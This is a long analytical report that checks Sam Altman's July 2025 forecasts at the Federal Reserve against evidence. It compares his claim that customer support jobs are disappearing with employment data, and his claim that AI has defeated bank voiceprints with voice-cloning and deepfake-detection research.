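# Sam Altman's July 2025 Federal Reserve forecasts on customer support jobs and voice-clone fraud

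## What Altman said at the Federal Reserve in July 2025

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 22 July 2025 he spoke at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington and made two forecasts about artificial intelligence. He said AI would take over some areas of work completely, and gave customer support as his example. He also said he feared a wave of fraud, because AI could now imitate the voices that some banks use to recognise their customers.

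The conference was an odd setting for either forecast because it dealt with capital rules, which set how much of a large bank's funding must come from its owners rather than from borrowing, so that the bank can absorb losses. The Federal Reserve's programme lists panels on leverage, stress tests and the extra capital that the largest banks must hold. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision, interviewed Altman about AI's effects on banks, businesses and consumers. Audience members, several from banks and financial firms, then asked questions. Altman's exact words, recorded in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), are more hedged and in places more ambiguous than the short quotations in the press.

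### The remarks on jobs

Bowman asked how AI might affect the labour market and productivity. Altman began with a disclaimer he likes to repeat to his staff, that "no one knows what happens next". He said the economy was too complex and the technology too new, and dismissed other people's "smart-sounding predictions". He nevertheless predicted "cases where entire classes of jobs will go away", though he did not yet name any, and said entirely new classes would appear. For the most part, he expected history to repeat itself, with better tools letting each person do more. Doctors, lawyers and programmers would work differently but remain in demand.

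Altman first mentioned customer support in a story about an Uber driver who told him that ChatGPT was running his small side business. It handled contracts and marketing and answered customer support emails. Altman stressed that the driver had taken nobody's job, since he could never have paid support staff and the business would have failed. This is only an anecdote, but it matters for any attempt to count jobs because AI can do a lot of support work without replacing any support workers.

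Altman put the forecast most forcefully later, when Peter Hooper of Deutsche Bank asked which areas would see the losses and gains. He first argued that the world is short of labour, citing the hour that patients spend in a doctor's waiting room. He then said, "Now some areas, again, I think just like totally, totally gone." He left out the verb before "totally", so he could mean that these areas are already gone or that they will be. The future is the more natural reading, because "again" refers back to the classes of jobs that he had said "will go away".

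Altman compared customer support calls past and present. A couple of years earlier, he said, a customer went through a phone tree, spoke to four people, waited for hours and often ended up with the problem unsolved. Now, he said, an AI answers at once, never transfers the call and can do anything a human agent at the company could. "It does not make mistakes," he added. He finished by saying, "When you call customer support, you're going to be talking to an AI."

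That explanation is narrower than "gone" because it describes only who answers the phone. A company could have an AI answer every call and still employ people to deal with disputes, check the AI's work or visit customers. But a bot that never made mistakes or needed to transfer a call would leave those people little to do, so Altman's description of the technology supports the stronger reading, that the occupation itself will disappear. Employment figures would help test that reading, while testing the narrower one requires data on how companies handle calls.

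Altman then contrasted customer support with medicine and programming. He said ChatGPT was already better at diagnosis than most doctors, but that he would not entrust his own health to it without a human doctor involved. On his account, then, a job disappears only if AI can do it and customers are content without a human. He said it did not bother him "at all" to have an AI handle a support call. Programming differed because of demand. He said programmers were ten times as productive as before, but thought the world wanted a hundred or even a thousand times more software, which would more than offset the labour saved.

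The argument that support jobs will disappear assumes that the bots are good enough, that customers will accept them, and that cheaper support won't lead companies to offer so much more of it that they still need the staff. Altman asserted the first, supported the second with his own preference, and did not discuss the third. The first is also in some tension with what he had told Bowman earlier in the same session, when he listed hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) among the risks that still needed work. He also listed prompt injection, in which an outsider tricks a model into revealing something it should keep private. Both risks apply to a bot that answers customers' questions and can see their accounts.

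Altman did not say when support jobs would disappear or how many would be lost. The only time frame in his reply to Hooper was for a wave of robotics, which he expected "in another three to seven years", or between 2028 and 2032.

### The remarks on fraud

A voiceprint is a stored numerical model of a customer's voice that a bank compares with a caller's voice to confirm their identity. A voice clone is AI-generated speech made to sound like a particular person. Banks began using voiceprints for wealthy clients more than a decade ago, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), and typically asked the customer to say a set challenge phrase over the phone.

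Bowman raised the subject by asking how to guard against criminals who impersonate individuals, though she acknowledged that Altman might not know much about it. He said that he was very nervous, and that it terrified him that "apparently there are still some financial institutions" that accept a voiceprint before moving a lot of money. He called the practice crazy and said, "AI has fully defeated that."

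Altman then said that AI had also defeated "most of the ways that people authenticate currently, other than passwords". His examples were taking a selfie, waving at the camera and speaking, which all rely on a camera or microphone. Passwords are an exception because they test whether a person knows a secret, which even a perfect imitation of their voice or face does not reveal. Altman did not mention one-time codes or security keys, so it is unclear whether "most" covers them.

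Altman then said, "I am very nervous that we have a significant impending fraud crisis". He gave the reason as "because of this", meaning the failure of the checks he had just listed. Taken strictly, he was predicting authentication fraud, in which a criminal gets a machine check such as a voiceprint to accept the wrong person. But he soon moved on to ransom calls, in which someone hears what sounds like their child or parent making an urgent plea. That is impersonation fraud, in which the criminal deceives a person into making or approving a payment. No voiceprint is involved, so a bank would not stop it by scrapping its voice system. Altman did not distinguish between the two, and whether a crisis has arrived may depend on which type one counts.

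Altman did not clearly say when the fraud crisis would come. Between mentioning the crisis and the ransom calls, he said that OpenAI and others had tried to warn people that the technology exists even if responsible companies hold it back. "Some bad actor is going to release it," he went on. He thought that this would not be very difficult, and added that it was "coming very, very soon". The nearest referent of those words is the release of the technology, but they could also refer to the fraud that would follow. His word "impending" does suggest that he thought the crisis was near.

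The same passage also complicates Altman's phrase "fully defeated". If a bad actor had yet to release the technology, then by his own account companies were still withholding some of the ability to defeat these checks. A laboratory can break a security check years before criminals do so at scale. Altman's claim was about what AI could already do, and it left open how many thieves could already do it.

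Last, Altman said the fakes, which were then voice calls, would "soon" be video calls that nobody could tell from reality. He said people would have to change how they verify who is calling them.

### Present claims and forecasts

Altman switched between describing conditions in July 2025 and predicting what would follow, often within a few sentences. The table separates his descriptions from his predictions and lists what he left open.

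| Remark | Present or future | What Altman left open |
|---|---|---|
| Support bots can do all that a company's human agents can, without mistakes | Present | Which bots and which companies; how anyone measured the errors |
| People who call customer support will be talking to an AI | Future | The date; the share of calls; whether a caller can still ask for a person |
| Some areas of work are "totally, totally gone" | Probably future (no verb) | The date; the number of jobs; the country; any area other than support |
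| AI has "fully defeated" the voiceprint | Present | How often an attack succeeds, against which systems, and who is able to mount one |
| AI has defeated most other checks except passwords | Present | Which checks, beyond selfies, waving and voice |
| A "significant" fraud crisis is "impending" | Future | The date; the losses or number of victims that would make a crisis; the type of fraud |
| A bad actor will release the technology | Future, "very, very soon" | Which technology; what would count as a release |
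| Fake video calls will be indistinguishable from real ones | Future, "soon" | Whether they must fool only people, or detection software as well |

Altman's claims about the present could be checked on the day he made them. One documented error by a support bot disproves "It does not make mistakes" as a literal statement, though a milder claim, that the bots err less often than people do, could still be true. His forecasts are harder to test, because anyone who makes a prediction with no date can always say that the time has not come. The evidence can still show whether events have moved in the direction he described, and how fast.

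### How the press reported it

The Associated Press report, which Fortune (2025) also carried, opens with Altman warning the financial industry of a "significant impending fraud crisis". The opening omits his words "I am very nervous that we have", which makes his fear sound more like an announcement. The report also ends his sentence about voiceprints at the word "authentication", leaving out that the voiceprint was being used to move a lot of money "or do something else". His main worry was large transfers, but the shortened version would apply equally to a customer checking a balance.

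The headlines went further than Altman did. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections* uses his verb but drops "apparently" and "some", so a reader could think voice identification is the normal way into a bank account. According to the full headline of a second Fortune article, Lichtenberg's *AI’s voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified* (2025), he is terrified of a fraud crisis "around the corner". In the transcript, he is terrified that some institutions still accept voiceprints, and "very nervous" about the crisis.

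The American Bazaar (2025) made the most substantial change to Altman's remarks. It applied the phrase "indistinguishable from reality" to voice clones that AI can make now, but Altman used it to describe video calls he expected soon.

### Altman's commercial interests

OpenAI stood to gain from both parts of what Altman said. In the Federal Reserve transcript he describes "a whole industry" that builds tools on OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies pay to use its models. He said those tools automate the tasks the Uber driver had given to ChatGPT, including customer support. He was praising AI support agents to possible buyers, and he named Morgan Stanley and Bank of New York as major partners. Near the end he joked, "I promise I didn't come here for the TV commercial", and told the audience that OpenAI would love to work with any of them.

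Altman had a second business interest, relevant to fraud, that does not come up in the interview. A News Hub Asia photo caption identifies him as chairman and co-founder of Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, formerly called Worldcoin. World says Altman conceived the project with Max Novendstern and Alex Blania. Its main product, World ID, is a digital credential meant to prove that a real human is behind an account or a message. If voices and selfies can no longer prove that, banks will need another method, such as the one World sells.

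World has since taken that offer directly to banks. On 19 October 2026, at the Money20/20 conference in Las Vegas, Blania announced "World ID for banking and finance". FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) describes a package of three existing products: the World ID app, a version for Zoom video calls, and AgentKit, which covers dealings that involve AI agents, meaning software that acts on a person's behalf. The package is meant to assure a bank that no deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, is behind a transaction, a client's request or a video call. bobsguide's *World Tackles AI Impersonation in Banking with World ID Launch at Money20/20* (2026) lists AI impersonation and deepfake fraud among the threats the package is meant to counter. These are close to the dangers Altman described to the Fed fifteen months earlier.

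World also needs the business. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that it had struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. Biometric Update described the company's trouble demonstrating revenue, despite a $2.5 billion valuation, and its plan to seek deals with American financial institutions. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that the bank tools include liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera. These checks do roughly the same job as the "selfie and wave" that Altman had called defeated, although World combines them with cryptographic credentials, which a fake face alone cannot forge.

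Altman had a commercial interest in both claims, but they could still be true. He had seen models that OpenAI had not released, so he was in a position to know things his audience did not. His fraud warning was also more than a sales pitch, since he told a room of bankers and regulators that his own industry's technology would help criminals. His interest matters because he gave no figures for either claim. His listeners had only his word, and he had a reason to overrate the new bots and underrate the old security checks. The best evidence therefore comes from sources other than AI vendors, such as government counts of support jobs and the fraud losses that banks and police record.

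## Are customer support jobs disappearing?

The number of customer service representatives in the United States was already falling by almost 5% a year when Altman spoke. Whether this decline means the jobs are "gone" depends on how the word is defined, and his remarks fit at least three definitions.

The mildest reading of Altman's forecast is that an AI will answer first, which wouldn't necessarily eliminate any jobs. Recorded phone menus have answered calls first for decades, so that standard is easy to meet. The share of problems that an AI resolves without a human is a more useful measure.

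In a stronger sense, "disappearing" means that the number of people working in customer support falls steeply. Altman gave no number, so any threshold is a judgement. Halving within ten years seems reasonable, which means a fall of 6.7% a year. In the strongest sense, which is the most natural reading of "totally, totally gone", the occupation ends, except perhaps for a small remnant.

### The American counts

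The official category closest to customer support is the customer service representative, but it is broader than the phone support Altman was talking about. It also includes people who handle refunds at a shop counter. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile of the occupation, *Customer Service Representatives*, retail trade is the largest employer, with 15% of the jobs. Insurers have 12%, and business support services, which include specialist call centre companies, have only 8%.

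The Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly employer survey, Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), gives the fullest count of customer support jobs. The total fell 4.6% from 2,858,710 in May 2023 to 2,725,930 in May 2024, then another 4.8% to 2,595,750 in May 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026).

If the occupation kept shrinking by 4.8% a year, half its jobs would be gone in about 14 years, by 2039 (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.952 ≈ 14). Losing nine jobs in ten would take about 47 years, though the rate may not stay constant.

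All three counts predate Altman's forecast, the latest by two months. They show that the occupation was already shrinking when he spoke, but they don't cover what happened afterwards.

The OEWS is also slow to show a sudden change. Each May estimate combines six rounds of the survey spread over three years, so the May 2025 estimate includes answers from as far back as November 2022. Four of those six rounds also went into the May 2024 estimate. According to its technical note, the Bureau of Labor Statistics updates the total number of workers at each workplace from recent records, but models the mix of occupations from all three years of answers. If companies replaced half their support staff with AI in a single year, the OEWS would take two or three years to show the full effect.

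A second official source, the Current Population Survey, collects data from households instead of employers. FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, publishes the survey's yearly averages for full-time representatives in *Employed full time* (2026).

| Year | OEWS, full-time and part-time (May) | Household survey, full-time only (yearly average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,858,710 | 2,157,000 |
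| 2024 | 2,725,930 | 1,936,000 |
| 2025 | 2,595,750 | 1,928,000 |

Employment fell by similar amounts in the two surveys over the two years, 9.2% in the OEWS and 10.6% in the household survey, but the timing differed. In the household survey, almost all of the drop came between 2023 and 2024, and the loss of 8,000 jobs in 2025 is too small for a sample survey to distinguish from no change. The OEWS blends three years of answers, so it could show the same abrupt drop as two even steps. But the household survey is noisier for a single occupation, so the true path may lie between the two.

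The household figures also give reason to doubt that AI caused the whole decline. Full-time employment rose by 16% between 2021 and 2023, and in 2025 it was still above its 2021 level. Some of the later fall may be companies cutting staff they hired during the recovery from the pandemic. The 2025 average includes only about five months after Altman's speech, and the 2026 average should appear early in 2027.

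### The official projection

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the occupation to shrink slowly. Its *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects a 5.3% fall, from 2,666,000 jobs in 2025 to 2,524,100 in 2035. (The starting figure is higher than the OEWS count because the projections cover more kinds of worker, including the self-employed.) Only cashiers and general office clerks are projected to lose more jobs, but the percentage decline is much smaller than the 13.2% projected for bank tellers or the 25.5% for data entry keyers.

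The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites self-service systems and mobile apps, which let customers do simple tasks themselves, and thinks technology will "gradually" extend this to more tasks. It also expects some companies to keep their own service centres to stand out from competitors, particularly for complicated matters such as confirming insurance coverage.

This projection should be treated with caution because the bureau's previous one appears to have underestimated how quickly the occupation would shrink. The bureau had projected about 2,660,000 jobs in 2034, but its new starting estimate for 2025 is already only 6,000 above that. Revisions to the underlying estimates may explain part of the difference, but the bureau could underestimate the speed of the decline again.

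Even with fewer jobs overall, the bureau expects about 289,500 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or move to other occupations. That is roughly 11% of the workforce. If every employer stopped replacing the people who left, headcount would halve in about six years without any layoffs. Layoff counts could therefore miss most of a steep fall in jobs.

### Call centres in other countries

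When a support job moves from Ohio to Manila, it disappears from American figures even though a person still does it. Global figures avoid this problem. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, puts worldwide call centre headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such declines in any earlier quarter since the series began in 2009. The decline started in high-income countries and was steepest in the latest quarter.

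This is a private estimate, but it comes closest to measuring what Altman described, since it covers call centres and runs to mid-2026, almost a year after his speech. A loss of 5.3% in under three years is about 2% a year. That decline fits the direction of his forecast but is much slower than a halving in ten years.

Outsourcing employment has so far grown in the Philippines, the largest centre for voice-based outsourcing. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, cites the industry's trade association, which counted about 1.9 million workers at the end of 2025 and forecast 1.96 million for the end of 2026. The association's 2022 plan called for 2.5 million jobs by 2028, but it now expects between 1.85 million and 2.14 million, and the low end of that range is below the 2025 count. Its president, Jack Madrid, blamed the lower forecast on AI,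 changes in what buyers want and stronger competition from other countries.

Rogelberg's August 2026 Fortune article, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, gives a much more optimistic account. It relies on Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who found that call centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025, nearly doubling to 2 million. Slok attributes this to the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource when it becomes cheaper to use. If AI makes each call cheaper, companies may serve more customers and need more staff. Altman applied this reasoning to programmers but not to support staff.

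Slok's figures and Revelio's can both be right. His total comes from the same trade association and looks like its figure for the whole outsourcing industry, which also includes IT and back-office work, so call centres alone may have grown less. It also covers only the Philippines, where jobs can grow while the world total falls, especially if companies in rich countries are still moving work there to save on wages. Slok's other evidence, that unemployment fell in India and the Philippines, is weaker because a national rate covers every kind of work and could fall while call centres were cutting staff.

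The Jevons argument holds for support jobs in general only if extra demand outweighs the labour saved worldwide, and in Revelio's figures it has not. According to Sellers, the research firm Cavell nevertheless forecasts that the number of human agents will grow from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, though it expects automation to prevent another 1.9 million jobs from being created. The global decline that Revelio measured makes the predicted growth look doubtful.

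### How much of the decline AI explains

Surveys of managers are one way to separate AI from other causes of job cuts. Gibson (2026), in *AI's effect on customer service headcount*, reports a survey of 275 customer service leaders by Gartner, a research and advisory firm. Only 21% said their organisations had cut human agents because of AI. Those organisations cut an average of 16.7% of the workforce over 18 months.

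If the organisations that made cuts were of typical size, multiplying the two numbers gives a rough estimate that AI removed about 3.5% of agents across the whole group in 18 months, or a little over 2% a year. That is close to Revelio's global rate of decline and about half the fall in the OEWS. The comparison is crude because the surveys cover different companies and periods, and because managers may be wrong about why they cut.

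The proportion of companies making cuts has barely moved. Gartner (2025) found in October that 20% of 321 leaders had reduced staffing because of AI, and the difference between 20% and 21% is well within sampling error. Gartner (2026) reported in April that a larger share, 31%, had made or were planning AI-related layoffs by early 2027.

In the survey that Gibson describes, 7% of leaders had already rehired people after earlier reductions, and another 11% planned to. If all those reductions were due to AI, a third of the companies that made cuts have since taken some staff back. Gartner had predicted that half would do so by 2027. Neither figure measures how many people were rehired. When Gartner (2026) announced its prediction in February, its analyst Emily Potosky said that AI "simply isn't mature enough" to replace human agents fully.

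Hiring freezes and transfers may matter more than layoffs. Gibson's article also reports that 45% of leaders had frozen hiring and 39% were moving agents into other parts of the business, compared with 20% using forced reductions. A tenth of the occupation's workforce leaves each year, so a freeze can shrink a department quickly. Managers who leave vacancies unfilled may not think of that as cutting staff because of AI, so the 21% figure could understate AI's effect.

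Headcount can also hold steady while AI takes over more of the work. In the October 2025 survey, Gartner found that 55% of leaders had stable staffing while handling more customers. That fits the mildest meaning of "gone", in which an AI answers first and people handle the rest. The evidence is indirect, because a company can serve more customers for many reasons, and the staffing figures do not include the share of contacts that end without a human.

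Company announcements are harder to interpret. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 customer service roles because "I need less heads," as quoted by Rogelberg. Salesforce sells AI support agents, so Benioff was also advertising his product. Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to replace call centre staff with AI and then reversed the decision, according to Ground News' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'*, an aggregator's summary of news coverage. The reversal shows that a company can misjudge how far AI could replace its staff, though one case proves little about the industry.

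Broader studies have not settled the cause either. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, summarises an analysis by Sarah Dong of Goldman Sachs, who lists customer service among the few fields where AI's effect on jobs has become visible. Dong counts 208,000 layoffs that companies across the economy have attributed to AI since May 2023. The OEWS recorded a larger loss, about 263,000 jobs, among customer service representatives alone in two years. Announced AI layoffs therefore cannot account for the decline. Other possible causes are unfilled vacancies, offshoring and weak hiring, and AI may be behind some of the vacancies.

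The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that tracks the American labour market, found no meaningful change in the mix of occupations through March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*. This is evidence against a general upheaval, but it is less informative about customer support, because one occupation can shrink by a tenth without much effect on the economy-wide mix.

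A comparison by Revelio Labs comes closer to isolating the effect of AI. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to rise in step with other office and administrative work. After ChatGPT launched, it stalled or declined while other white-collar work kept growing. A weak economy would normally have hurt both. Offshoring also doesn't explain the difference well, because these countries usually receive the offshored jobs. The timing does not prove that AI was responsible, since older automation such as self-service apps was spreading too. But the comparison makes AI a more likely cause than the American figures alone would.

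### The price of an AI answer

Companies will replace human agents with a bot only if it is cheaper as well as capable, but Altman assumed that capability would be enough. Gartner predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, which Sellers notes is more than many offshore human agents cost today. Gartner analyst Patrick Quinlan expects full automation to be "prohibitively expensive for most organizations".

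The threat differs by country. At the American median wage of $21.53 an hour, $3 buys a little over eight minutes of a representative's time. Rogelberg gives monthly wages of about $243 to $1,948 for Filipino call centre workers, so $3 buys between 15 minutes and two hours of their time, assuming a 160-hour month. Wages exclude management, equipment and office space, and AI prices could be lower than Gartner expects. Still, if the forecast is roughly right, AI will undercut American agents well before it undercuts Filipino ones. That would match the order in which Revelio saw the decline begin.

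### Altman's later statements

Altman had softened his language by September 2025. Roche (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Now Claims AI Will Take Customer Service Jobs*, reports that Altman told Tucker Carlson he was confident that many people who provide support by phone or computer would lose their jobs, because AI would do the work better. He was forecasting a steep fall in the number of customer support jobs, with some remaining.

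Altman went further on 26 May 2026, in an interview with the chief executive of Commonwealth Bank. He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) quotes him as "delighted to be wrong about this". He said his intuitions had been "just off", but that the risk "still may" materialise. Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects.

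Neither account has him mentioning customer support, and other coverage conflicts on what he conceded. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* says he admitted being wrong that AI would wipe out entire categories of jobs, a broader admission than the quotation it prints. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says he conceded that customer support would largely disappear, but the Reuters report contains no such remark. *Sam Altman Softens Stance on AI Replacing Jobs* (Willing, 2026), written for a customer service trade publication, repeats the "totally, totally gone" line but quotes no retraction of it. He does not withdraw the claim in any of the quoted remarks.

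They do weaken one assumption behind it, that customers would be content without a human. By May 2026 Altman had tried letting an AI answer his messages and gone back to answering some himself. "We really do care about our interactions with people," he told the bank's audience. Messages from colleagues differ from billing queries, and many callers may care only that someone fixes the problem. But he now thought that the need for human contact would protect many jobs, and he did not exclude customer support. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, Reuters noted, so a gentler message about jobs had commercial appeal.

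In August 2026 he gave a different reason for the delay. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes him from a podcast, where he said he had expected much faster disruption after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, particularly in the software business. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said, because people keep using the same tools and buying from the same companies. Inertia would only postpone the loss of support jobs, whereas a lasting preference for human contact would save some of them.

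## Has AI defeated voiceprint authentication?

Altman's fraud forecast rests on his claim that AI has already "fully defeated" voiceprints. He was right if he meant that a voiceprint is no longer safe as a bank's only check on a caller. But the literal claim goes too far, because the best defences still stop most synthetic speech in some tests.

### How a voiceprint check works

A customer enrols by repeating a phrase or talking for a while. A neural network turns the recording into a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that describes the voice rather than the words. The bank stores this list as the voiceprint. On later calls, the software makes a new list from the caller's speech and scores how similar it is to the stored one. A common score is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and near 0 if the lists are unrelated.

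The bank accepts the caller if the score reaches a threshold. Amazon's Voice ID, a product for call centres, let each company choose a threshold from 0 to 100, according to Amazon Web Services' technical page *AuthenticationConfiguration*. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances of impostors but increases false rejections of genuine customers, whose voices can sound different because of a cold or a bad line.

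The numbers in this table are invented. They show how a system can reject human impostors very well and still accept clones.

| Threshold | Strangers accepted, per 10,000 calls | Genuine customers rejected, per 10,000 calls | Clones accepted, per 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 50 | 8,500 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 300 | 6,000 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,000 |

At a threshold of 0.60, the system accepts one stranger in 10,000 but six clones in ten. Clones pass far more often because they are made from the customer's voice, which a stranger would match only by luck. Raising the threshold to 0.70 would turn away a quarter of the bank's real customers and still admit a fifth of the clones.

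Official accuracy figures also don't measure resistance to deliberate imitation. The US standards agency, NIST, requires biometric systems to accept no more than one impostor in 10,000, but its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* defines that test with "zero-effort" impostors, who make no attempt to imitate the customer.

Banks can add a second program that checks the audio for traces of speech software, regardless of whose voice it is. A clone then has to pass as human as well as resemble the customer. Amazon's product gave a separate score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that a voice was fake, according to AWS's *VoiceSpoofingRisk*.

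### Three meanings of "defeated"

In the weakest sense, "defeated" means that a cloned voice has passed a voiceprint check at one or more banks, which a single documented case would prove. In the strongest sense, it means that clones pass often and cheaply, even when the bank runs software to detect them. Proving that would take repeated, authorised attacks on live bank systems, with published success rates and costs.

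In an intermediate sense, "defeated" means that a voiceprint is no longer safe as the only check before a bank moves money. Laboratory tests can support this claim if clones pass so often that real systems would have to perform vastly better than those tested to be safe. Altman's complaint was about voice as the only check, although "fully defeated" sounds like the strongest claim. In the Federal Reserve transcript, he describes a customer saying a challenge phrase, after which "they just do it".

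### Tests of clones against voiceprints

The weakest claim was already true when Altman spoke. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account using a clone of his voice from a free service, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. Cox tested only his own account, so the result doesn't show how often a thief would succeed.

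*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) reports that security auditors have since got synthetic speech past voice systems in use at banks, so the Lloyds case was not isolated. But an auditor needs only one success to prove a weakness, so these tests are also poor evidence of how often attacks fail.

In a laboratory test, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source systems, using 20 minutes of speech from each person (*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*). They set their voiceprint model to accept only 0.01% of human impostors, but it accepted 43.1% of the clones from one system, 56.2% from another and 82.7% from the third.

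The paper's abstract says that clones can bypass "commercial" systems, but the experiment used a single research model and recordings from a speech database. It involved no live bank, and this part of the test had no detector. A bank's own system could do much better, but it would have to do thousands of times better for its voiceprint to stop clones as reliably as it stops strangers. This strongly supports the view that voice is unsafe as the only check.

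An earlier test in English points the same way. ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in which teams compete to detect fake speech. Its organisers, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, report an equal error rate of about 5% for a standard voiceprint system against human impostors, and much higher rates against synthetic speech. (The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same share of callers. Guessing at random gives 50%.)

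### How well software detects clones

Detectors work well on fakes from cloning systems they were trained on, and much worse on others. Hong and colleagues built a detector with an error rate of 0.83% on systems in its training data. On a small set of 326 clips, about half of them fakes from eight newer systems, the error rate rose to 24.84%.

Multiplying their two results gives a rough estimate of how many clones would get past a combined defence. If the detector missed a quarter of the clones and the voiceprint accepted 43% to 83%, 11% to 21% would pass both checks. The true share could be higher, because the two tests used different clones and the most realistic ones may be more likely to pass both. At the setting where it misses a quarter of clones, the detector would also reject a quarter of genuine customers.

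The ASVspoof results are more favourable to the defence. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe entries from 53 teams, including a telephone track that tested voiceprints and detectors together. The fakes came from methods absent from the organisers' training data, and some included distortions designed to fool the defences. The organisers scored each system by adding up its weighted errors:

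cost = 1.58 × (share of genuine customers rejected) + 0.16 × (share of human impostors accepted) + 0.84 × (share of fakes accepted)

A system that accepted every caller would score 1. The best entry, which combined 12 detectors with one voiceprint model, scored 0.07. Even if all its errors were accepted fakes, it let in at most about 9% of the fakes (0.07 ÷ 0.84, allowing for rounding). A method is hard to call "fully defeated" when a version of it stops more than nine fakes in ten.

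That score slightly overstates the system's performance, because the organisers calculated it at the best possible threshold, which they could find only by knowing which clips were fake. A bank has to choose its threshold beforehand. The same team's stand-alone detector ranked first in its category, but at the organisers' preset threshold it classified every clip the same way. Simply rescaling its scores largely fixed the problem.

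Thieves can also choose cloning software that a detector's makers have never seen, which is a harder problem to fix. The organisers retested four of the leading stand-alone detectors on older challenge data and on internet clips of celebrities and politicians. Error rates of 3% to 4% on the original challenge rose above 10% in all but one case, and reached 26.6% in the worst.

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms at a bank, because nearly all its callers are genuine. Suppose that one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice. In a million calls, a detector with a 3.3% error rate would catch about 97 of the 100 clones and wrongly flag some 33,000 genuine calls. The bank could make the detector less strict, but would then miss more clones.

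Phone lines also make cloned voices harder to detect, because they compress speech and can remove the traces that detectors use. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026), AASIST, a widely used detector, was trained only on clean recordings and had an error rate of 46.7% on audio from the ordinary phone network, barely better than guessing. A simpler detector, built on a feature of speech that survives compression, had steadier error rates of 21.6% to 25.0% across the phone formats, but these are still far too high for a bank to rely on it.

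Training detectors for phone calls can help greatly. *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes a detector designed for degraded calls. Its error rates were 0.60% and 0.63% on the two audio formats it handled worst, though errors increased when the connection lost a lot of data. AASIST's near-failure therefore reflects its clean training data as well as the phone line. An independent comparison of commercial detectors on phone audio may soon give a clearer answer. The testing company Podonos has prepared 4,524 clips in two telephone versions but had published no results for them by November 2026, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting one vendor's detector.

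### What NIST and the banks decided

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), published in the month of Altman's talk, prohibit voice authentication for people logging in to government systems: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." The ban applies even when the user also presents a phone or security key. For the biometrics it does allow, NIST recommends that systems accept fewer than 7% of fakes in testing. The guidelines do not bind private banks, but they are the clearest official support for Altman's view.

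British banks have kept voice checks. In early 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, ruled on a complaint from a customer who had failed the Voice ID check at first direct, part of HSBC UK (*DRN-5929733*). The ombudsman found it reasonable for the bank to rely on the check because a voice "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". NIST takes almost the opposite position, and Cox's test had shown three years earlier that a voice can be imitated. The ruling relies on first direct's confidential account of its technology and cites no test against clones.

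Halifax also uses voice recognition, but only for some customers. In a 2026 ruling, *DRN-6253088*, the Financial Ombudsman Service accepted Halifax's refusal to tell a man why he was not eligible, and treated the design of security systems as mainly a commercial decision for the bank. Lloyds Bank, where Cox's clone succeeded, still promises on an undated customer page that nobody else can use a customer's voice to get into the account.

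These banks have a reason to keep the technology. HSBC UK (2021) credited Voice ID with stopping almost £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in a year, when 2.8 million customers used it. The figure dates from before convincing clones were cheap, and it leaves out any fraud in which the system accepted a clone. Still, it suggests that voice checks stopped many thieves who had a customer's personal details but could not copy the voice.

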